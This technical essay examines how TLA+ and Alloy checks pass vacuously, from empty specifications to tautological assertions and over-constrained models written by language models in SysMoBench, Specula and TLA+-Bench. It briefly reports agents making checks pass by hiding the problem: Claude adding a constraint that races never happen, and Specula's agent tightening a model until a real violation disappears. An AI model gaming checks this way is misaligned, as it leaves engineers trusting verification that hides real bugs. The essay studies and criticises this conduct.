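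Merz proposed putting the limit inside the fairness assumption, as `WF_vars(Constraints /\ InternalActions)`. Fairness then requires progress only in states within the limit, so a run that ends at the limit still counts as fair. The specification writer also has to weaken the property so that it tolerates operations the limit cuts off. Merz warned that if every run ends at the limit, the check has verified nothing.

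Newcombe dropped the constraint. He made the sets of identifiers finite and added guards that stop new operations from starting when the identifiers run out but let operations already under way finish. TLC then refuted the properties he knew to be false and found bugs he had planted in the specification.

It matters which steps carry the limit. Vanlightly (2023), in *The importance of liveness properties (with TLA+ Part 2)*, specified a gossip protocol, in which the machines of a cluster tell each other which of them are still running. A machine that others wrongly believe dead refutes them by raising its own generation number, and nothing bounds that number. Jack Vanlightly tried three limits:

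| Limit | Result of the liveness check |
|---|---|
| State constraint keeping the generation below 3 | TLC checks no behaviour |
| Guards on the steps that raise the generation | False alarm, because a machine can no longer refute the last accusation |
| Guard on the step that makes a false accusation | Works as intended |

His rule is to "be restrictive with perturbations and liberal with recovery". The resulting model still excludes runs that exceed the limit on false accusations, so its pass covers only clusters in which such accusations eventually stop. He chose this over-constraint and can state it openly.

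### Properties that would hold anyway

Some liveness checks pass vacuously because of the property being checked. "A leads to B" passes if A never occurs, which is antecedent failure again. The test `A ~> FALSE` detects this whether A is unreachable or excluded only by the temporal assumption.

A related slip is to leave out the "always". The formula

```
(st[1] = "waiting") => <>(st[1] = "critical")
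```

looks like the requirement that a waiting process eventually enters. Without `[]` in front, TLA+ evaluates the "if" part only in the initial state, where the process is idle, so the formula holds for every lock design, including the no-entry one. Kuppe (2023), in *About always and eventually*, found a vacuous formula of this sort in a user's question and suggested trying it with `[]` in front. Markus Kuppe is one of TLC's maintainers.

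Vanlightly also warns against relying on reachability checks for liveness. Such a check shows that some run reaches the wanted state, but other runs may still loop forever without reaching it. Both a passing "leads to" property and a successful reachability check are therefore needed.

TLC reports "Temporal formula is a tautology (its negation is unsatisfiable)" when a temporal formula is true of every behaviour whatever the model, such as "the process eventually enters or it never does". This message can be wrong. 钱 received it for the two-phase commit specification, whose property was not a tautology. The message went away when Merz removed a fairness assumption on a step that changes nothing, and Kuppe announced a correction to TLC in July 2022.

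TLC is less strict with invariants. It checks the invariant `TRUE` without any warning, according to Lightrun's *Bogus violation when checking liveness property*, a copy of a report from TLC's issue tracker. The tautology message doesn't help with Wright's module either, because "A eventually reaches 999" is false of most behaviours and so isn't a tautology. It passes only because the specification allows no behaviours.

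### Whether TLC should warn

The people who replied to Wright treated TLC's verdict as correct. In *Trouble Verifying Sorting Property on A Simple Spec* (2021), a list member called Alex explained that a false statement implies every other statement and that TLC was doing what Wright had told it to do. Alex agreed that a warning would be fair. Wright accepted the explanation and said he had not known the term "vacuous truth".

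Helwer and Queinnec had already asked for a warning. Merz told Helwer that TLC could perhaps detect a specification with no behaviours, but that this would be of limited use because it would miss less drastic cases. Lamport told Queinnec that the only way to find out that a specification disallows behaviour it should allow is to check a property it shouldn't satisfy. Merz is right that a warning would miss cases like the idle lock, but it would have caught Wright's two specifications, Helwer's and both of Queinnec's, which allowed no behaviours at all. Users can already test for this by hand with `<>FALSE`, so TLC could presumably run a similar check automatically.

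Vanlightly reports that the TLA+ Toolbox, the graphical editor for the language, displayed a warning when he combined a state constraint with liveness checking. According to a comment in Lightrun's *spurious violation of an obvious temporal property*, a maintainer was also working in July 2022 on a warning about specifications that include a formula of the form `[]S`, where S describes a single state. Such a formula restricts the states without appearing in `Next`. The comment does not show whether that warning was ever released, and the warning would not have applied to Wright's `<>[](A = 0)`.

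Unlike a warning about empty specifications, a check for machine closure would also find the idle lock. Helwer (2024), in *Is there a decision procedure for telling whether a spec is machine-closed?*, asked whether such a check was possible. Merz answered in December 2024 that the problem is decidable for finite-state systems, but that he knew of no tool that implements a check. There is no sign that TLC has added one since, or that it warns about a specification with no behaviours.

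## A published project whose assertions restate their own definitions

Wright's specification passed every temporal check because it allowed no behaviour. A model that does allow behaviour can still pass trivially if its properties only restate its definitions. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, Wayne (2026) examined a published project with this problem, in which a language model had written the Alloy and TLA+ models.

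To judge by its names, the Alloy model describes a network of machines that exchange snapshots of data about security threats. A snapshot may or may not be signed, and a policy determines whether unsigned ones are acceptable. The rule for accepting a snapshot is a predicate:

```
pred canImport[p: Policy, s: Snapshot] {
  p.allowUnsignedImport = True or s.signed = True
}
```

The file contains two assertions about this rule. `UnsignedImportMustBeDenied` states that `canImport` is false if the policy does not permit unsigned imports and the snapshot is unsigned. `SignedImportMayBeAccepted` states that `canImport` is true if the snapshot is signed.

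Let P stand for "the policy permits unsigned imports" and S for "the snapshot is signed". Since `canImport` is just a name for "P or S", the assertions unfold to this:

- Denial: (not P and not S) implies not (P or S)
- Acceptance: S implies (P or S)

| P | S | P or S | Denial | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | holds | holds |
| true | false | true | holds | holds |
| false | true | true | holds | holds |
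| false | false | false | holds | holds |

Both assertions hold in every row, so they are tautologies. They require only that True and False be different values in Alloy.

The published file does not compile, so nobody can have obtained these passes from it. It uses Alloy's Boolean values without the line `open util/boolean`, which loads them, and Wayne concludes that the project's author never ran it. With that line added, both assertions would pass vacuously. Wayne would also replace the Boolean with a subset of signed snapshots, the usual style in Alloy, but the assertions would still be tautologies.

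The model does contain a question worth checking. Each snapshot has a set called `signatures` as well as the Boolean `signed`, and nothing connects the two. Suppose the author had asserted that every snapshot imported under a strict policy carries at least one signature:

```
assert ImportedSnapshotHasSignature {
  all p: Policy, s: Snapshot |
    (canImport[p, s] and p.allowUnsignedImport = False)
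      implies some s.signatures
}
```

If the model included the missing line, Alloy would refute this assertion with a snapshot that is marked as signed but has no signatures. The real system may well set the mark only after verifying a signature, but then the model should include that rule, and the counterexample would have prompted the author to add it.

### What the established tests make of the two assertions

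The model has no facts, so an unsatisfiable core could not contain any. Jackson treats a core with an assertion and no facts as the sign of a tautology, which is correct here. But every passing assertion in a model without facts has such a core. The core of the denial assertion would also include both halves of the import rule, so a user could easily mistake the result for a healthy pass that depends on the whole definition.

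The replacement test from IBM's hardware work counts both passes as non-vacuous if the engineer treats `canImport` as a unit, because every replacement makes the assertion fail. In the denial assertion, `canImport` stands under a "not", so its strictest replacement is *true*. The assertion then becomes "no unsigned snapshot ever meets a strict policy", which Alloy refutes with one such pair. In the acceptance assertion, the strictest replacement is *false*, and Alloy also refutes the resulting assertion, "no snapshot is signed". Replacing the "if" parts with *true* produces "no snapshot may be imported" and "every snapshot may be imported", which are both false.

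Unfolding the definition first helps with only one of the assertions. Replacing P with *false* turns the acceptance assertion into "S implies S", which still passes, so the test reports that the policy has no effect on it. An engineer would probably dismiss that report, since signed snapshots are supposed to be acceptable under any policy. The denial assertion fails after any single replacement, so the test exposes the problem only if the engineer replaces all mentions of P, or all mentions of S, at once.

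A specification is *inherently vacuous* if it is vacuous whatever system it describes. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a test for this that needs no model: replace one mention of a signal with a constant, then check whether the original specification already implies the stronger version. This test also finds the acceptance assertion but misses the denial assertion, for the same reason as before. A solver could settle both cases by checking whether each unfolded assertion is true by itself.

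Mutation testing gives the most misleading result. An import rule that depends only on P and S has one answer for each of the four rows in the table, so there are 16 possible rules, the original and 15 changed versions. The denial assertion fixes the answer in the last row, and the acceptance assertion fixes it in the two rows where S is true. One row is left free, so only two of the 16 rules satisfy both assertions. The assertions kill 14 of the 15 changed rules, or 93%, which would exceed the 85% threshold that Krishnamurthy's group set for generated hardware assertions. The surviving rule refuses unsigned snapshots even if the policy permits them. Adding a third assertion, that P implies `canImport`, would raise the score to 100%, but the three assertions together would just restate the rule.

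*TLA-Prover* (2026) describes a language model trained to write TLA+ specifications, and relies on mutation testing to rule out tautological invariants. Mutation testing catches an invariant such as `TypeOK == TRUE`, because no change to the design can violate it. An invariant that repeats one line of the design would probably pass the mutation test, because changing that line violates it.

The two import assertions act as a second copy of the rule, so if someone later edits the rule by mistake, one of them will probably fail. Wayne similarly says that if they do anything at all, they check that `canImport` was defined correctly. But the assertions have the same origin as the rule, so they can share its mistakes. If the network should also refuse signed snapshots from an owner it no longer trusts, the rule and both assertions are all wrong, because none of them mentions the owner.

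Every property that passes follows from the model's definitions, including mutual exclusion in the locked design, but passes differ in how much of the model they depend on. Mutual exclusion follows only from the initial state and all three steps together, and a designer can get each of these right individually and still get the combination wrong. The import assertions follow from a single definition, and the model has no steps that could interfere with it.

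Wayne's *Some tests are stronger than others* (2023) defines one property as stronger than another if every system that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Once the stronger property has passed, checking the weaker one adds no information about correctness, although it can help locate an error after a failure. The two import assertions are tautologies, which are the weakest possible properties because every system satisfies them.

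### A flag and a decision set in the same step

The TLA+ part of the project repeats itself in a similar way. Its step `GadgetPayload` apparently represents the arrival of a malicious payload, and two of its four lines are these:

```
gadgetDetected' = TRUE
decision' = "block"
```

The invariant `NoExploitAllowed` is `gadgetDetected => decision = "block"`. The two lines make it true in the next state whenever the model takes this step.

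Unlike the Alloy assertions, the invariant isn't a tautology, because a state in which the flag is on and the decision is to allow the payload would violate it. TLC would find such a state if another step changed the decision without clearing the flag, so the invariant can catch a forgotten update. It also passes the replacement test. Replacing the decision with *false* gives the claim that no gadget is ever detected, which becomes false as soon as TLC takes the step. A mutation that changes "block" to "allow" in the step makes the invariant fail.

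The larger problem is that the invariant is named "No exploit allowed" but covers only exploits that the system has detected. The step sets or preserves four variables, and none of them records, independently of the detector, whether a payload is dangerous. The model cannot represent an exploit that the detector misses, or a decision that the system makes before the detector has finished, and those are the cases a security engineer would worry about.

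Comparing the formal statement with the English requirement might reveal this kind of gap. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) had one language model translate a formal statement into plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second model, the judge, compare the translation with the requirement. They tested this on contracts and theorems in four other formal languages. The method averaged 88% to 93% accuracy across correct and incorrect statements, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw both texts. When the judge also saw the formal statement, the gain nearly disappeared with the strongest judge. A blind translation of the TLA+ invariant would read something like "if a gadget has been detected, the decision is to block", and a reader comparing this with "no exploit is allowed" might notice the missing cases.

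The same method would probably approve the Alloy assertions. Translated into English, the denial assertion means that a strict policy refuses unsigned snapshots. This is what its author wanted to require, but the assertion is still empty because the model defines the requirement to be true. Concrete test cases like those of Cunha and Macedo would be more useful if somebody wrote them from the requirement instead of the rule. For example, a test that expects Alloy to find no importable unsigned snapshot under a strict policy would fail.

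### Obvious and subtle properties

Wayne uses these examples to distinguish two kinds of properties. *Obvious* properties fail because someone left out a guard or forgot to update a variable. *Subtle* properties fail because of concurrency, because the system can go several ways, or because a mistake has its effect several steps later. He considers obvious properties useful for confirming that a model behaves as expected, but thinks the real value of formal methods comes from subtle ones, which language models seldom write.

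Wayne's *Some thoughts on good spec properties* has an example of the subtle kind. A bank transfer checks that the sender's balance covers the amount and sets the variable `ready`, then pays the recipient, then takes the money from the sender. One possible property is that whenever a transfer is ready, the sender's balance covers the amount. This repeats the check almost word for word, just as `NoExploitAllowed` repeats its step, and it always holds with one transfer at a time.

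The property fails with two transfers. Suppose Alice has 5 and two transfers of 5 each pass the check before either takes any money. After the first finishes, her balance is 0 and the second is still ready, which violates the property. Two steps later her balance is −5. So a property that repeats a line of the design can be well worth checking if another step can run between that line and its use. Wayne prefers the property that no balance falls below zero, because it describes a failure that people outside the system can see and also covers other kinds of step that might be added later. He would also keep the narrower property, because its counterexample is shorter.

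The import model could be made subtle in the same way, by checking the policy in one step and importing the snapshot in a later one. An administrator could then tighten the policy between the two steps. The claim that the network never imports a snapshot that the current policy forbids would fail, and the author would have to decide whether that matters.

Wayne had already found language models weak at this in June 2025, when he tried Claude 3.7 as an agent and reported the results in *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (2025). Claude corrected syntax errors, explained error traces of more than 20 steps and turned a precise description of a property into TLA+. When he asked it to suggest properties itself, almost all were trivial, uninteresting or too closely tied to implementation details, though he had not tried asking for properties that might be violated. When TLC found a race between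 two processes, Claude often suggested permitting the race or adding a constraint that races don't happen. Adding that constraint over-constrains the model, as in the one-at-a-time lock.

By March 2026 Wayne reported that about 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contained the word "Claude", and that he saw weak properties in almost every specification written by AI. He was partly answering predictions that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, such as Martin Kleppmann's, which *9th December 2025* (2025) summarises. He replied that making specifications easier to write doesn't make software more correct if they verify nothing.

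These are one consultant's impressions. Wayne did not count properties or draw a sample, and he may see an unusual selection of projects. His evidence on liveness is even weaker. The week before, he and a client had tried to get Claude to write a good liveness property or *action property*, which restricts a system's steps rather than its states. Claude could not do it even with explicit instructions, and Wayne did not know whether the cause was a lack of training data or the difficulty of such properties.

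### A stale-read property from an expert's model

Wayne gives a counterexample. Cheng Huang, whose 2025 account of using language models on Azure's code first interested Wayne in the subject, later generated a specification with a property called `NoStaleStrictRead`. The model keeps a log of reads and commits, and the property requires that no read return an older version of a data chunk than one committed earlier in the log.

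The property probably comes from Huang's work on 3FS, DeepSeek's open-source distributed file system. Huang's *Lamport Agent* (2025) explains how 3FS handles reads. Several machines form a chain, each with a copy of the data. A write enters at the head and is committed when it reaches the tail, which then sends notice of the commit back up the chain. If a machine holds a write but hasn't yet received that notice, it must query the tail for the latest version before answering a read.

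If a faulty design left out that question, version 2 could reach the tail and commit before a machine in the middle received notice of the commit. That machine would still answer a read with version 1, and the log would show a commit of version 2 followed by a read of version 1. No single step of the design contains the property, and violating it takes events on at least two machines in a particular order.

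Before writing any TLA+, Huang's agent, which ran on GPT-5.1, documented how the code works normally, then how it handles failures, and then wrote down seven safety properties and one liveness property. This order makes it harder for a property to copy a line of the model, because the model doesn't exist yet. The properties still come from the code, though, so a mistake in the code could carry over into them.

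Huang describes the process as largely automatic and broadly applicable. Wayne suspects it also helped that the system, possibly 3FS, already had a complete specification in P, another modelling language, and that Huang was an expert before he used a language model. Wayne has noticed that he, too, can get more interesting results than most of his clients. He accepts that language models would still be valuable if they cut the practice a beginner needs from 80 hours to 20, but says they might only cut it to 75. Deciding between these explanations would take a trial in which beginners and experts used the same model on the same system.

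### Reports after March 2026

Wayne warned that his article might be "laughably obsolete by June". He repeated its main points at the end of July in a podcast episode, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Formal methods with Hillel Wayne* (2026). According to YouTube Summaries' *Formal methods, TLA+ and what AI can't specify* (2026), which is based on an imperfect automatic transcript, he said that an AI model asked for properties writes trivial ones such as "either P or not P is true", and that it does worse on liveness. He was still relying on his tests from March, so the episode adds no evidence about newer models.

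*A field report of using Alloy with agent-based development*, a 2026 post on the Alloy forum, gives a more favourable account. Its author is an engineer who leads teams building distributed systems meant never to go down. Agents write all the teams' specification documents, including the Alloy models, in a workflow that begins with the invariants. A separate tool gathers the evidence for each requirement, including the Alloy model, and people judge whether it is sufficient.

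The author says the teams have measured that adding Alloy finds defects in their specifications, especially as a system changes, but have seen no measurable improvement in the code the agents generate. Junior engineers did very well, which the author attributes to the workflow coaching them and forcing them to think about invariants first.

If the checks found these defects, at least some of the generated assertions were capable of failing. However, people also notice mistakes while writing or reading a model, and the report does not distinguish defects found that way from defects found by the checks. It gives no numbers for the defects and does not estimate how many assertions merely restate a definition. The teams' experience with formal methods varied greatly, and some had none. But the author knows Alloy well enough to teach it, and detailed written instructions guide the agents, so the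 good results may still depend on an expert, as Wayne suspects.

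## A generated ZooKeeper model with a step that is wrongly blocked

Wayne's examples passed because their properties were weak. Even strong properties can pass too easily when a generated model leaves out behaviour that the real code has. *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* (2026) describes such a model, which Claude Sonnet wrote for ZooKeeper. The article was published by SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers. It comes from the team behind SysMoBench, a benchmark for generated TLA+ models, and Specula, an agent that writes them.

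ZooKeeper is a service that helps the machines of a distributed system agree on shared data, such as configuration settings. One of its servers is the leader, and if it fails, the others elect a new one by sending each other votes. Each round of voting has a number, its *epoch*. Every server stores its current epoch, and every message carries an epoch.

A server may receive a message from a later epoch than its own, because another server noticed the failure sooner. ZooKeeper's code then raises the server's own epoch to match and handles the message. In Claude Sonnet's model, the step that handles a message has this guard:

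```
m.electionEpoch <= logicalClock[s]
```

Here `logicalClock[s]` is the epoch of server s. If the message comes from a later epoch, the step is impossible and the server never catches up. A faithful model would have no such guard and would update the epoch as part of the step:

```
logicalClock' = [logicalClock EXCEPT ![s] = Max(@, m.electionEpoch)]
```

The symbol `@` stands for the server's old epoch. According to SIGOPS, the guard removes states that the real code enters in every election round.

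### A server that cannot catch up

Suppose ZooKeeper runs on three servers, A, B and C, and C has crashed. A and B are in epoch 1, and each still holds a vote from C. A server that starts a new round moves to epoch 2, throws away its old votes and sends its new vote to the other server. A server that catches up after receiving a vote from epoch 2 does the same and also records that vote. O stands for a server in the old epoch, N for one in the new epoch that has not recorded the other's new vote, and V for one that has. Each state is written as two letters, the first for A and the second for B.

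If only A notices the crash, the faithful model goes from OO to NO when A starts the round, to NV when B catches up and records A's vote, and to VV when A records B's vote. The blocked model stops at NO, where B is in epoch 1 and the waiting message is from epoch 2. It never reaches NV or VV, so no server records a vote in epoch 2. An invariant such as "if both servers have each other's vote, they choose the same leader" then passes by antecedent failure, because its condition is never true. It would pass whatever rule the servers used to choose a leader.

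The mistake is harder to see if B can also notice the crash and start the round itself. B then reaches epoch 2 without A's message and can handle the message afterwards:

| Handler | Who can start the round | Reachable states | Rounds started | Messages handled | No next step at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A | OO, NO, NV, VV | 1 | 2 | VV |
| Blocked | A | OO, NO | 1 | 0 | NO |
| Faithful | A or B | OO, NO, ON, NN, NV, VN, VV | 4 | 6 | VV |
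| Blocked | A or B | OO, NO, ON, NN, NV, VN, VV | 4 | 4 | VV |

The "messages" and "rounds" columns count the steps that TLC would take while exploring the model. The reachable states are identical in the last two rows. The blocked model lacks only two steps, from NO to NV and from ON to VN, in which a server catches up.

Those steps matter if the code has a bug in them. A hypothetical bug would be that a server keeps C's old vote when it catches up. A faithful model of the buggy code would violate the invariant that a server in epoch 2 holds no votes from epoch 1, and the counterexample would have only two steps. The blocked model satisfies the invariant because its servers can reach epoch 2 only by starting a round, which clears their votes.

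### Counting states and steps

TLC prints the number of distinct states it finds. A total of two would alert anyone who expected an election, but the last two rows of the table have the same total. Nobody knows the right number for a real system in advance.

Action coverage is more useful because it shows which step is missing. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, print a model of Etcd, a distributed database, that contains a completely blocked step. Claude Sonnet 4 generated it, also from source code. The step in which a server answers a request for a vote contains, in simplified form, these two lines:

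```
messages' = messages \cup {reply}
messages' = messages \ {m}
```

The line with `\cup` adds the reply to the set of messages and keeps everything already there, including the request m. The other line removes m. No set satisfies both, so no server can ever answer a vote request. TLC reports no error because it just finds no next state for the step. Without answers no server can win an election, and the only steps that can ever happen are the two that start an election and the one that advances a timer. Any invariant about leaders would pass. Action coverage would expose the fault at once, because it would show a count of zero for answering vote requests and for every step that depends on it.

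Coverage misses the fault in ZooKeeper's handler when both servers can start a round. TLC takes the blocked step four times and the faithful step six times, so neither appears unused. An action can run thousands of times without ever running in the case that matters. Splitting the handler into separate steps for messages from an earlier, the same and a later epoch gives a more informative count. But whoever makes the split has to know that messages from a later epoch need handling, which is what the model's author got wrong.

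A count of zero can also be intentional. Specula's models often switch off particular steps, such as crashes, to keep the search small. The count alone doesn't show whether a step was blocked on purpose or by mistake.

### Claims that should fail

If only A can start the round, a reachability check with the invariant "B never reaches epoch 2" reveals the wrong guard. TLC finds a violation of the invariant in the faithful model but not in the blocked one.

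If either server can start the round, no invariant about these states can tell the two models apart, because both reach the same seven. The engineer has to make a claim about steps:

```
NeverCatchesUp == [][\A s \in Server, m \in messages :
    HandleNotification(s, m) => m.electionEpoch <= logicalClock[s]]_vars
```

The claim is that no server ever handles a message from a later epoch. TLC should refute it with the run OO, NO, NV. If the claim passes, the model never lets a server catch up. The right-hand side is the wrong guard itself, which suggests a way to find such claims. For each guard in a generated model, the modeler asks whether the real system ever acts when the guard is false. If it does, the modeler writes the claim that it never does.

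Some passes have a harmless cause. If the user has limited the model to a single epoch, no message can come from a later one, so the claim passes for the faithful model too. It also passes if TLC runs out of time before it reaches the case. A successful check shows only that the behaviour can occur in at least one case. It could still be blocked when three servers are involved, or when the message arrives after a crash.

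### What the deadlock check hides

If only A can start the round, TLC's deadlock check finds the blocked step, because the model has no next step at NO. But the check also reports a deadlock for the faithful model at VV, where the election is over. If the author has switched the check off to avoid that report, TLC explores the blocked model's two states and reports no error.

It is safer to add a do-nothing step, as in the noughts-and-crosses model, and allow it only at VV. TLC then still reports a deadlock at NO.

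Leaving the deadlock check on doesn't help if some step is always possible. In the printed Etcd model, a leader can always send a heartbeat, a message that tells the other servers it is still running, and any other server can always advance its election timer. TLC would never report a deadlock, even though no server can ever be elected. The blocked lock design with timeouts passed the deadlock check for the same reason. This problem is probably common in generated models of real systems, since timers and repeated messages are normal in distributed systems.

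The check also stays silent in the last row of the table, where B gets past the blocked message by starting a round itself.

### Comparing the model with the running code

All these checks examine only the model, so an engineer has to supply knowledge of what the real system does. SysMoBench gets some of that knowledge by running the system's code. Its eleven systems are four components for concurrent programs from the operating system Asterinas, such as a spinlock, and seven distributed systems or protocols, including Etcd, Redis's replication code and ZooKeeper's leader election. The ZooKeeper code is the largest, at 5,360 lines of Java.

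The benchmark evaluates each generated model in four phases:

| Phase | What SysMoBench measures |
|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether the model is valid TLA+ |
| Runtime | The share of the model's actions that TLC takes without an error |
| Conformance | The share of the code's actions that match the model in recorded runs |
| Invariants | The share of the evaluators' properties that the model satisfies |

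The runtime phase is thus a form of action coverage. Alloy has no built-in notion of an action, so Cheng and colleagues instead measure how many of a model's variables and fields ever receive a value.

The evaluators supply each property as a template, and a different language model from the one that writes the TLA+ fits the template to the names in the generated model. A review of the benchmark on the blog emptysqua.re calls this a blind test, since the language model writing the TLA+ has to satisfy invariants it doesn't know about. Keeping the two tasks separate prevents weak properties like those in Wayne's examples, and makes it harder for one misreading to produce both a bad model and a property that fits it.

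It doesn't prevent vacuous passes, because a blocked model satisfies other people's invariants just as easily as its own. The results for Etcd in the 2025 paper suggest that this happens. All the models in the table come from Claude Sonnet 4, the only one of four language models whose Etcd models reached the last two phases:

| How Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the Etcd model | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
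|---|---|---|---|
| From the code and a description of what to model | 25.0% | 7.7% | 69.2% |
| By translating the code statement by statement | 66.7% | 15.4% | 92.3% |

The translated model satisfied 92% of the invariants although it matched the code on only 15% of its actions. It is probably not the model printed in the paper, since two thirds of its actions ran. Some of these passes may be sound, because a model can misrepresent details that an invariant does not depend on. The paper does not report how many were vacuous. Across all systems, the generated models violated 8.3% of the safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and 41.9% of the liveness properties. Over-constrained models would produce this pattern, since removing behaviour can't violate an invariant but can stop a run from making progress. Cheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak reasoning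 about time and to missing or wrong fairness assumptions.

### Transition validation

The 2025 version of the conformance phase used *trace validation*. The evaluators added logging to the real system, recorded a run and used TLC to check whether the model could produce the same run. The 2026 version, which SIGOPS calls *transition validation*, cuts each recorded run into *windows*, each made up of an action and the states before and after it. TLC checks each window separately, which gives a pass rate for each action.

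For ZooKeeper, one window would start with a server in epoch 1 that receives a message from epoch 2, and end with that server in epoch 2. The model's handler can't make that move, so the window fails. The test finds the blocked step even if B can also start a round itself, because it checks the step directly, regardless of which states the model can reach by other routes. Nobody has to think of the case beforehand, as long as it occurs in a recorded run.

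Claude Sonnet's model also contains the opposite error, which lets it enter states that the real system never enters. ZooKeeper stores one vote per sender, so a new vote from a server replaces its old one. The generated model adds each new vote to a set and keeps the old ones. Suppose C votes for A in epoch 1 and again in epoch 2. The set now holds two votes for A. If a later step counts votes without checking who sent them, it will count a majority of the three servers even though only C has voted. This kind of error usually causes a false alarm rather than a vacuous pass, because the model can violate invariants that the real system satisfies. Transition validation also catches it, because the real state after the action contains one vote and the model's contains two.

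The incorrect guard can hide this second error. If a server never reaches epoch 2, it never records a second vote from anyone, so the set can't contain two votes from the same sender. Someone who corrected the guard might see an invariant fail for the first time and conclude that the correction was wrong.

Transition validation can itself be vacuous. In one run of the benchmark, the action `AcquireUpReadLock`, in a lock from Asterinas, had no windows because the recorded runs never used the corresponding code. The model could have blocked that action, or let it do anything, without failing a test. SIGOPS points out that the method reports the gap clearly but can't fill it. The scoring formula in the 2025 paper divides the number of actions that the runs covered without a mismatch by the number of all logged actions, so an action that never ran lowers the score.

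Simplified states can also weaken the comparison. The windows may include only the length of a server's log (its list of recorded operations) and the term of the log's last entry. A term is a numbered period of leadership in Etcd. Actions that read entries in the middle of the log then need looser tests, which are currently written by hand.

### Scores in 2026

SIGOPS reports that the latest leading language models average about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants, but nearly 100% on syntax. Runtime scores range from 30% to 92%. The models do well on the small Asterinas locks and much worse on the distributed systems. According to the article, they tend to reproduce textbook versions of a protocol and miss how a particular program divides it into steps.

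The SysMoBench leaderboard's results are more favourable. A copy of its data file from April 28, 2026 lists eleven language models, whose scores average 70% on conformance and 62% on invariants. GPT-5.4 has the highest conformance score (88%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest invariant score (81%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 75% on Redis's replication code, whereas SIGOPS gives it 25% overall on the same system.

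Neither source explains the difference. For both measures, the article's averages are about two thirds of the file's, possibly because the article counts models that failed an early phase as zero. The file may also be unreliable, because its header describes all the numbers as placeholders, although a later comment says the scores come from a results file. Both sources give Specula full marks. In the file, it scores 100% in every phase on all eleven systems, using Claude Opus 4.7.

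In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five other systems, including MongoDB, for which they wrote the invariants by hand. Specula scored 100% with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 81% without Specula and 82% with the official TLA+ tools. With weaker language models, Specula scored 93% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47% (Claude Haiku 4.5). TLC could run only about half of the actions in Haiku's models.

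The results are not fully independent, because eight of the Specula paper's nine authors also worked on the benchmark. Specula also runs trace validation while it builds a model and repairs the model until it passes, so a full conformance score partly reflects optimising for the test. The score is still informative, because a model with the blocked ZooKeeper guard would not get full conformance if the recorded runs included a server catching up.

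### Checking in both directions

Specula reads a system's code, writes a TLA+ model and invariants, and adds logging to the code so that it can compare the code with the model. If it finds a violation, it tries to reproduce the violation in the real system. It alternates between trace validation, which detects behaviour that the model lacks, and model checking, which can detect behaviour that the model should not have.

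Using only one of these is risky. When a model of the database Kudu failed to match a recorded run, the agent repaired it by letting a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message with new entries arrived. The model then matched the run, but a delayed message could now delete a committed entry, and TLC found that this violated the invariant that servers agree on committed entries. The correct repair overwrites entries only if they conflict with the new ones.

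The agent can also make the reverse mistake. When TLC finds a violation caused by a real bug in the code, the agent may take it for a modelling error and tighten the model until the violation disappears, which over-constrains the model and hides the bug. Cheng and colleagues expect trace validation to reject the tightened model, but it can do so only if a recorded run contains the excluded behaviour. Specula is designed to find bugs that ordinary runs seldom reach. One was a deadlock in libgomp, a library for parallel programs, that went unnoticed for about five years. Specula reproduced it by inserting a precisely timed delay. A guard that excluded this deadlock would probably have passed trace validation. The paper does not measure how often the agent hides bugs in this way.

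Specula also over-constrains models deliberately. For each scenario it examines, it derives a smaller model from a full one, for example by setting the crash limit to zero or by replacing a whole election with a single step that picks a valid leader. Any violation in the smaller model is also a violation in the full one, but a pass does not carry over. Checking a model without crashes provides no evidence about crashes, and checking one with a single-step election could not reveal a mistake in how servers catch up.

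Only 0.9% of the invariants that Specula generated for 48 systems are liveness properties. Specula mostly relies on TLC's deadlock check for liveness, though it also checked temporal formulas for a few models that TLC could explore completely. The deadlock check would miss a server that is stuck while its timers keep running.

Specula's strongest evidence is that it reproduces violations in real code. Its latest version reported 136 bugs in 14 systems and reproduced all of them, though two had no observable severe consequences. Counting earlier versions, it found 249 bugs across all 48 systems, and developers have confirmed 68 of them. Reproducing violations protects well against false alarms, but when a check passes there is no violation to reproduce. The paper acknowledges that a model can still differ from the code in ways that were not caught, and that checking can miss bugs that depend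 on those differences.

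## Thirty passing specifications examined in TLA+-Bench

SysMoBench's evaluators write the properties, so a language model can't pass by choosing weak ones. TLA+-Bench, from the Loyola University Chicago group that also produced *TLA-Prover*, relies more on the language model. It contains 403 TLA+ specifications from public repositories, and all 403 pass TLC. Each has a *configuration file* that tells TLC what to check. A language model reads GPT-5's English description of a specification and writes its own version, which TLC then checks with the original's configuration file.

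In July 2026 the group tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025, on 100 of these specifications, giving each model one attempt per specification. Of the 300 outputs, 30 passed: 16 from Claude Opus 4.5, 10 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4 from GPT-5. The group then examined whether those 30 passes were meaningful.

### Names from the reference, definitions from the language model

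A configuration file names the formula that describes the design and the properties to check, and gives values for any constants. One of the benchmark's specifications describes a clock that shows only the hour. Its configuration file amounts to two lines:

```
SPECIFICATION HC
INVARIANT HCini
```

TLC looks up both names in the specification that the language model wrote. The reference therefore determines which names TLC checks, but the language model determines what they mean. A language model that defined `HCini` as TRUE would pass this check if the rest of its specification ran. None of the 30 passes relied on a literal tautology like this, but the group found other reasons to discount many of them. It reports four success rates:

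| Grading | What counts as a success | Successes out of 300 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names supplied | TLC passes the output, and the prompt included the names that the configuration file uses | 56 | 18.7% |
| Default | TLC passes the output, and the prompt included only the description | 30 | 10.0% |
| Substantive | As in the default, but the specification also reaches more than one state and the property is neither a tautology nor a type invariant | 12 | 4.0% |
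| Mutation | As in the default, but TLC must also fail the output once TRUE replaces the invariants | 5 | 1.7% |

The first row comes from a separate set of outputs, and the other three come from grading the same 300. The group argues that benchmarks should publish such a range because a single figure doesn't show the choices behind it.

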